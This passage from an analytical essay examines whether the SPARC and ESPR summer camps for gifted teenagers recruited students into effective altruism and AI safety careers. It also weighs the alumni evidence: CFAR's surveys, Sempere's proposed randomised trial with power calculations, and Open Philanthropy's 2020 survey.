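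The reader was only partly reassured. Even if colleagues had restrained Shen, the reader reasoned, a staff with more people like him might not have. And if many colleagues had felt the need to object, many must have thought the camp was at risk of becoming a recruitment exercise. Shen largely gave way, agreeing that it was wrong to advertise one thing and do another. He said the exchange had left him more convinced that running ESPR fully on the views in his review would be a mistake.

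Shen is credible about his own aims, because admitting them did him no good. His claim that the camp turned out fairly neutral deserves more caution, since he made it while being criticized. But his complaint that the curriculum was too scattered supports that claim, and he made the complaint before anyone accused him of anything.

No one answered the reader's underlying point that the camp's honesty should not depend on who is on the staff. The next year's announcement, *ESPR 2018 Applications Are Open!* (2018), listed the programming language Haskell, decision theory, motivation and global health as example topics. Global health is a favourite cause of effective altruists, but only applicants who already knew that would have seen the connection.

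### How far the criticism applies to SPARC

ESPR and SPARC were probably more alike than Davey suggested. According to Open Philanthropy, CFAR had modelled the European pilot on SPARC. Shen's account also makes Davey's description of ESPR as focused on AI risk hard to believe, at least for 2017. Shen wanted more effective altruism and rationality, and complained that cryptocurrencies and salsa diluted the curriculum. That complaint would be unlikely if the camp had been devoted to AI risk, one of the movement's main causes. If Davey was right, however, Shen's account would be a poor guide to the broader camp in California.

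The criticism is stronger against SPARC in one respect, because its organisers had made careers in AI safety part of their formal application to FLI, while Shen was describing a personal hope that some of his colleagues opposed. The funders' reasons were online, so nobody was hiding them, but a 16-year-old applying to a mathematics camp is unlikely to look up its grants. Whether SPARC passed the reader's test depends on what it told applicants and their parents directly. Zhang did not describe that, and Chen said only about it that the camp looked on paper like one for mathematics or computing.

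In SPARC's favour, Zhang had a stated policy against pushing students and was willing to let them skip classes. A later staff member wrote that SPARC and ESPR had long debated how much to expose students explicitly to effective altruism, and had mostly settled on "fairly little", along with frank conversations about its good and bad sides. The staff member distinguished exposure to the movement from exposure to its ideas.

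A student who never hears the movement's name is under less pressure to join it, but would need the name to look up what its critics have written or to explain to a parent where the ideas came from.

### The wider argument about recruiting teenagers

In the fullest published defence of such camps, *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that effective altruists had become too pessimistic about reaching high school students. Many of his points came from Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy. He thought earlier attempts would have failed with university students too, because they had been short and had hardly selected their audience. SPARC and ESPR were the only programmes he knew of that chose teenagers for talent the way effective altruist groups at top universities could.

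He argued for starting early because teenagers have more free time, can practise better habits of thought for longer, and can still choose their university courses with a purpose in mind. At a workshop he had run for people newly interested in the long-term future, about two thirds said they had first heard of effective altruism before they were 18. He also said younger people might be easier to "convert", because "they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting".

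If teenagers are easier to persuade because they judge their teachers less well, their agreement is weaker evidence that the ideas are good. Several commenters on the post objected to the word "convert", which Shlegeris defended as standard marketing language. Another pointed out that good students often try to please authority figures, and may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. Staff would then wrongly think their teaching had worked.

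Shlegeris also listed possible harms, mostly from the rationality community rather than from effective altruism. Young people might become isolated, neglect their college work or drop hobbies that would have made them better thinkers. Some might find the thought of AI risk disorienting. He judged none of these harms decisive.

One commenter, who first attended ESPR at 17, called it an "incredibly positive experience" but still found outreach to schoolchildren more ethically questionable than outreach to university students, because schoolchildren are more impressionable. The commenter knew others who had rather negative experiences, much more with the camp's rationality side than with effective altruism, "which wasn’t strongly emphasised". This fits Shen's picture of a varied camp and suggests that recruitment may not have been the main risk to students.

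Someone else replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so effective altruists might as well offer theirs with care. The answer was that most teenagers never face such strong and deliberate influence from any group, and that effective altruism demands more of a person's life than most of the alternatives. A free residential camp run by people the students admire clearly influences them strongly, whatever its staff intend.

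People also disagreed about whether recruiting early works. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, the most engaged respondents first heard of the movement at a median age of 22, and engagement was highest among those who got involved at 20. People who joined at 17 were about as engaged as those who joined at 22 or 23. The survey gives little support to the idea that high school is the best time to start, though it doesn't show that starting then is useless.

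In *Joey's Quick takes*, a series of short posts on the EA Forum, Joey made a related objection to all outreach to people under 20, without mentioning SPARC. Such outreach felt to him like targeting the naive, which he thought a movement with good ideas should not need to do, and people that young had years to lose interest. But he had discovered effective altruism in his early twenties and thought he would have gained a lot from hearing about it sooner.

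The most concrete criticism in the discussion of Shlegeris's post concerned safeguarding at ESPR. CFAR had allowed a man who was later credibly accused of serious abuse to assist at the camp. He invited an underage student to leave early and go with him to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, and persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission. Other staff stepped in to stop the trip, but by then the student had already decided not to go. CFAR said it did not believe any students had been harmed, and called the decision to let him help at the camp particularly unwise.

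## What is known about the alumni

SPARC helped AI safety through its students only if some of them went into AI safety or similar work and would not have done so without the camp. Anyone who kept in touch with the campers could check what work they went into, but nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. This difficulty is serious for SPARC because its students were exceptional before they arrived. A teenager with an olympiad medal has a fair chance of ending up in AI research, and of hearing about its risks there, without going to a summer camp.

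Most of the evidence bears only on what alumni did, and much of it concerns CFAR's adult alumni or the European camp.

### Individual stories

In its 2026 fundraising appeal, SPARC wrote that its alumni had founded "high valuation companies" and published "notable research", but it gave no names or numbers. Stories about former campers, such as those about the company AlphaSheets and a shared "hacker house", suggest that these campers were ambitious and stayed in touch, but they aren't evidence about AI safety.

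Chen, who attended before 2016, credited SPARC with making him more reflective, more protective of his time, and readier to drop a class or activity that added little to his life, though these habits would help in any career. He wrote that many students who had also been to the training camp for the American olympiad team agreed they had learned more at SPARC.

The best public example of a camper who went into AI safety is Neel Nanda, who attended ESPR, the European camp, and later led a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. In a comment on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, he wrote that he thought the camp had "significantly increased my expected lifetime impact", but he didn't say what he would have done without it.

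Shlegeris wrote in the same post that "a decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni had gone on to work directly on the causes effective altruists rank highest, but he gave no figure. One reader, Ryan Carey, couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the rest of Europe who had come through SPARC, EuroSPARC or a schools programme called SHIC and was now working full time in effective altruism. This suggested to him that fewer than 1% of participants went on to do so. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that at least a couple of people at the Future of Humanity Institute had been through one of the programmes, though he didn't know whether that was why they were there.

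Jan Kulveit, ESPR's director, thought it was too early to judge. The first European campers had been 16 to 19 in 2016, so most were probably still studying. Carey had already allowed for this, but he thought American data could be very useful because SPARC had been running for eight years. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, hadn't seen any data from SPARC either, and said it could change his mind about recruiting in high schools.

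Jaime Sevilla gave a much higher figure. He had looked at the results of similar programmes and was excited about the career path of one participant in three. He warned that he didn't know how much of this the programmes had caused, that he had an incentive to be optimistic, and that the judgment was subjective. A promising career path is also a much lower standard than a full-time job in effective altruism. He added that a few outliers usually account for most of the impact of such programmes, so even an accurate percentage could be misleading.

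### CFAR's case studies and surveys

CFAR did more to track the adults who attended its workshops. In *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR’s Impact on Existential Risk*, CFAR (2017) compared what alumni had done with guesses at what they would have done without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire, a researcher at MIRI, estimated that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect to be very accurate on such questions. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, guessed that he would most likely have joined anyway, but half a year later. The case studies cover staff at MIRI, FLI and the discussion platform Arbital. They credit CFAR's workshops and its training for prospective AI safety researchers, and none of them mentions SPARC.

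Later that year CFAR (2017) published an impact report based on a wider survey. It had asked all its alumni in May 2016, and again with a revised survey in June 2017, whether contact with CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world. Staff then read each answer and counted a person only if they judged that the person was on a high-impact path, that this path was substantially better than the old one, and that CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Donors had to have given at least $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give 5% of their income, and the $5,000 had to be money they would not have been expected to give without CFAR.

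Of 894 alumni, 159 passed, or about 18%. They included:

- 28 people who had taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety but had no job in it yet
- 15 who had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it
- 19 who had worked with other organisations in effective altruism or AI
- 32 who counted mainly because of their donations

CFAR put OpenAI and DeepMind in the same category as the charity evaluator GiveWell, so readers can't tell how many of the 19 were making AI safer rather than more capable. That distinction matters a great deal if the aim is to reduce the risk from AI.

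The true number could be higher than 159, because about half the alumni never filled in the survey and a quarter of those who did gave too little information for CFAR to judge. But CFAR's own staff did the judging, and they relied largely on what alumni chose to tell them. A reader of the *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* (CFAR, 2017) complained that the impact report didn't list the unreliability of self-reports among its limitations.

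CFAR didn't say whether the 894 included SPARC's campers. It mentioned SPARC only as an employer, in a category of 13 people who had worked with CFAR, ESPR or SPARC. The campers were probably not included. The test was designed around careers and donations, which few teenagers have, and CFAR wrote in its retrospective that it was gathering follow-up data mostly on its introductory workshops. Even if the campers were included, the published figures don't separate them from the adults.

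CFAR also asked for interviews with 29 of its highest-impact alumni and completed profiles of 22. The interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing, a wording meant to counter politeness. People tend to say yes when asked whether CFAR helped them, but they also tend to say that a life without CFAR would have been worthwhile when asked about that instead. All 12 of those working directly on AI safety knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for 8 of them. Similarly, in the survey, 32% of people already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community passed CFAR's test, compared with 14% of the others.

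### Shen's estimates for ESPR 2017

Shen's figures on ESPR are the most informative for either camp. When the organisers asked the 2017 students how glad they were to have attended, 72% answered 9 or 10 out of 10. Shen estimated that about 67% (20 students) came away with something they could use, and about 17% (6 students) gained a lot in terms of effective altruism or rationality. He based these estimates on survey answers and his own impressions. They are rough, since the first implies a group of 30 students and the second a group of about 35.

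Satisfaction just after a programme is a weak guide to what students do later. SHIC, which taught effective altruism in high schools, suspended its workshops after falling short on its main measure of success. One explanation it gave was that students were less engaged than its end-of-programme surveys had suggested. ESPR was longer and much more selective, so its students' enthusiasm may have been more lasting, but a rating out of 10 can't show that.

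Most of the students who did best by Shen's measure had known about effective altruism or rationality before they arrived. The same was true of the 2016 students, and Shen counted himself among them. If 10 of 30 students arrive with an interest in effective altruism, and half of those 10 would become deeply involved in it however they spent the summer, then 5 of the 30, or 17%, will be deeply involved a year later even if the camp has no effect. Because of this selection problem, differences between alumni and other people may reflect how the camp chose its students rather than what it did.

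A camp could raise its apparent success rate by admitting more students who already agreed with it. Shen had come to favour giving prior exposure more weight in admissions, even if that meant accepting somewhat less technical ability. That may be sensible if students with prior exposure gain the most from a camp, but it would make the alumni look better even if the camp had no effect on them.

Shen thought the camp had mattered to the students who already knew the ideas. Most came from places without a strong local community, and he doubted they would have become more involved without ESPR. He admitted this was hard to verify and that he was probably biased towards students who thought as he did. One 2017 participant replied that they had been involved before the camp and would have stayed involved without it, although ESPR might have brought them into closer contact with others in the movement.

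Shen also said he would change his mind about whom to admit if students with little previous connection to the ideas had suddenly become very involved. It wasn't clear to him that this had happened.

### Sempere's plan for a trial

A randomised trial would deal with the selection problem. The camp would choose more good applicants than it could take, admit some of them by lot, and follow both groups. Because chance alone would decide who attended, a large enough later difference between the groups would be due to the camp. Nuño Sempere worked out how ESPR might do this in *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*. Sempere, a former ESPR student who had returned as a junior counselor, marked the document as tentative and asked readers not to distribute it until he was surer of his conclusions.

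He wanted ESPR to find about 90 excellent applicants a year, admit 30 and use the other 60 as a control group. ESPR would have to advertise perhaps four times as widely to find them. It would pay students $10 to $15 for each survey they completed, because rejected applicants would otherwise have little reason to answer. He considered offering a donation to charity instead, but thought this would attract mainly the most altruistic students and distort the results.

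Persuading the staff was harder. On average, they would have to turn away one of the two most promising applicants. They would also have to refuse that person the next year and keep them out of SPARC, which was similar enough to spoil the comparison. Sempere considered a compromise in which the staff would rank 40 applicants, admit the best 20 and draw lots among the rest. That would leave only 10 students in each group, far too few to learn much from.

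Small numbers were a problem even for the full design. Sempere (2018), in *Power calculations*, computed the smallest effect that a trial would be likely to detect. He measured effects in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's scores normally spread, and used two common requirements. If the camp had no effect, the trial should have only a 5% chance of appearing to find one. If the effect was real, the trial should have a 90% chance of finding it. For large groups, the smallest detectable effect is roughly

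(1.96 + 1.28) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and 1.96 and 1.28 come from the 5% and 90% requirements. With 20 students in each group, this gives 3.24 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 1.02. Sempere's more exact method, which allows for the extra uncertainty in small samples, gives 1.05. An effect of that size would put the average camper above about 85% of the students who had been turned away, and few educational programmes achieve anything close to it.

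More summers of data would make smaller effects detectable, but progress would be slow. The table shows the smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations, under Sempere's pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about how many people would answer each year.

| Summers | 20 campers and 20 others a year | 30 campers and 60 others a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
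| 4 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Even four summers of data with perfect response rates could not reliably reveal an effect size of 0.2. Detecting one would take 526 people in each group, or nearly 18 years of camps with 30 students each. An effect this small is realistic, since CFAR's most prominently displayed result for its adult workshops was a 0.17 increase in life satisfaction.

A trial would have a better chance of detecting a large change in careers. If 5% of the rejected applicants and 20% of the campers went into AI safety, about 100 people in each group would be enough to meet the same requirements. ESPR could have reached that number in four years, but would then have had to wait several more for the students to finish university and find jobs.

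Sempere suggested extending the trial to SPARC once it had proved feasible at ESPR. He was less keen on a single trial covering both camps from the start, because SPARC put more emphasis on mathematics olympiads.

Sempere also wrote that Open Philanthropy might be giving ESPR "perverse incentives" to the extent that it preferred case studies now to stronger evidence two to five years later. A camp that depends on its funder has reason to collect good stories quickly, and little reason to start a trial that might embarrass it. He thought the stories would look much the same whatever the camp achieved, since almost every kind of course has glowing testimonials. He pointed out that Arbital, one of CFAR's success stories, had since failed. In *On an RCT for ESPR*, he argued that the profiles of ESPR's own alumni were no better, because there was no control group and the students came from a pool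 of extremely bright applicants.

The charge is conditional, and Sempere offered no evidence that Open Philanthropy had rejected a proposal for better research. Its follow-up questions to SPARC were about management and fundraising, which suggests that it wasn't pressing for such research. Since Sempere didn't want the document distributed, Open Philanthropy may not have seen it. In its 2015 study of workshop participants, CFAR had already objected that a control group would require finding people who wanted to attend and forbidding them to. For the workshops, Sempere suggested that CFAR could admit people at random to either this year's programme or the next, and use those who were waiting as the control group. But this wouldn't reveal much about careers, because everyone would have attended long before their careers began.

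### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Two years later Open Philanthropy did a substantial study of its own, though not a trial, surveying 217 people between September and November 2020. Most were doing longtermist work or interested in it. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, and asked them what had helped them reach that position.

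This design starts with successful people and traces what influenced them, whereas a study of SPARC would follow the campers forward. It can show that a programme mattered to some people who did well, but not what proportion of its students did well. It also misses nearly everyone who was put off or drifted away, as Rose acknowledges. The research was done too early for most of the campers from 2016 to 2019, who were still students or had only just graduated. Rose thought that most of the influences it recorded had occurred between 2015 and 2018, and that it had missed many people who had entered the field very recently because the advisers didn't know them yet.

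Open Philanthropy found that the respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, and 27% of them at 18 or younger. When asked what age would have been best for them, their answers averaged about 16. Many wished they had known about the ideas before choosing what to study at university, and only five people wished they had heard later.

This is encouraging for high school programmes, but everyone who answered had embraced effective altruism. Someone who heard about it at 16 and disliked it would not have been invited. Rose also warned that respondents might want to seem like ideal effective altruists, or might remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were. He still considered the answers meaningful evidence for outreach to high schools.

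The survey also asked respondents whether they would have found it very useful to attend a summer programme for high school students who were already somewhat engaged with effective altruism or longtermism and wanted to go deeper. SPARC chose its students mainly for mathematical ability, so the answers about this hypothetical programme don't apply directly to SPARC.

Other questions came closer to measuring the effect of real programmes. Respondents listed whatever in their teenage years had increased their impact, including any "particular event or program", so a former camper could have named SPARC. They also rated 34 organisations, works and meeting places on a scale from hindering their impact a lot to helping it a lot. Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points, and the most helpful of the 34 received about 40 times as many as the least helpful. Rose placed CFAR in a "second tier",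 below 80,000 Hours, university groups and others. CFAR's rating reflects all of its work, not SPARC alone.

Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure. It worried that a full list would make readers think worse of the low scorers than the evidence justified, since the results depended heavily on whom it had invited and on when each programme had been most active. The concern is fair for SPARC, a small camp whose students were mostly too young to take part. But because the full results are unpublished, outsiders can't check what the survey found about SPARC, if anything. Open Philanthropy had those results when it gave SPARC its largest grant, in 2022, and it offered to discuss sharing more of them with people who needed them for their work.
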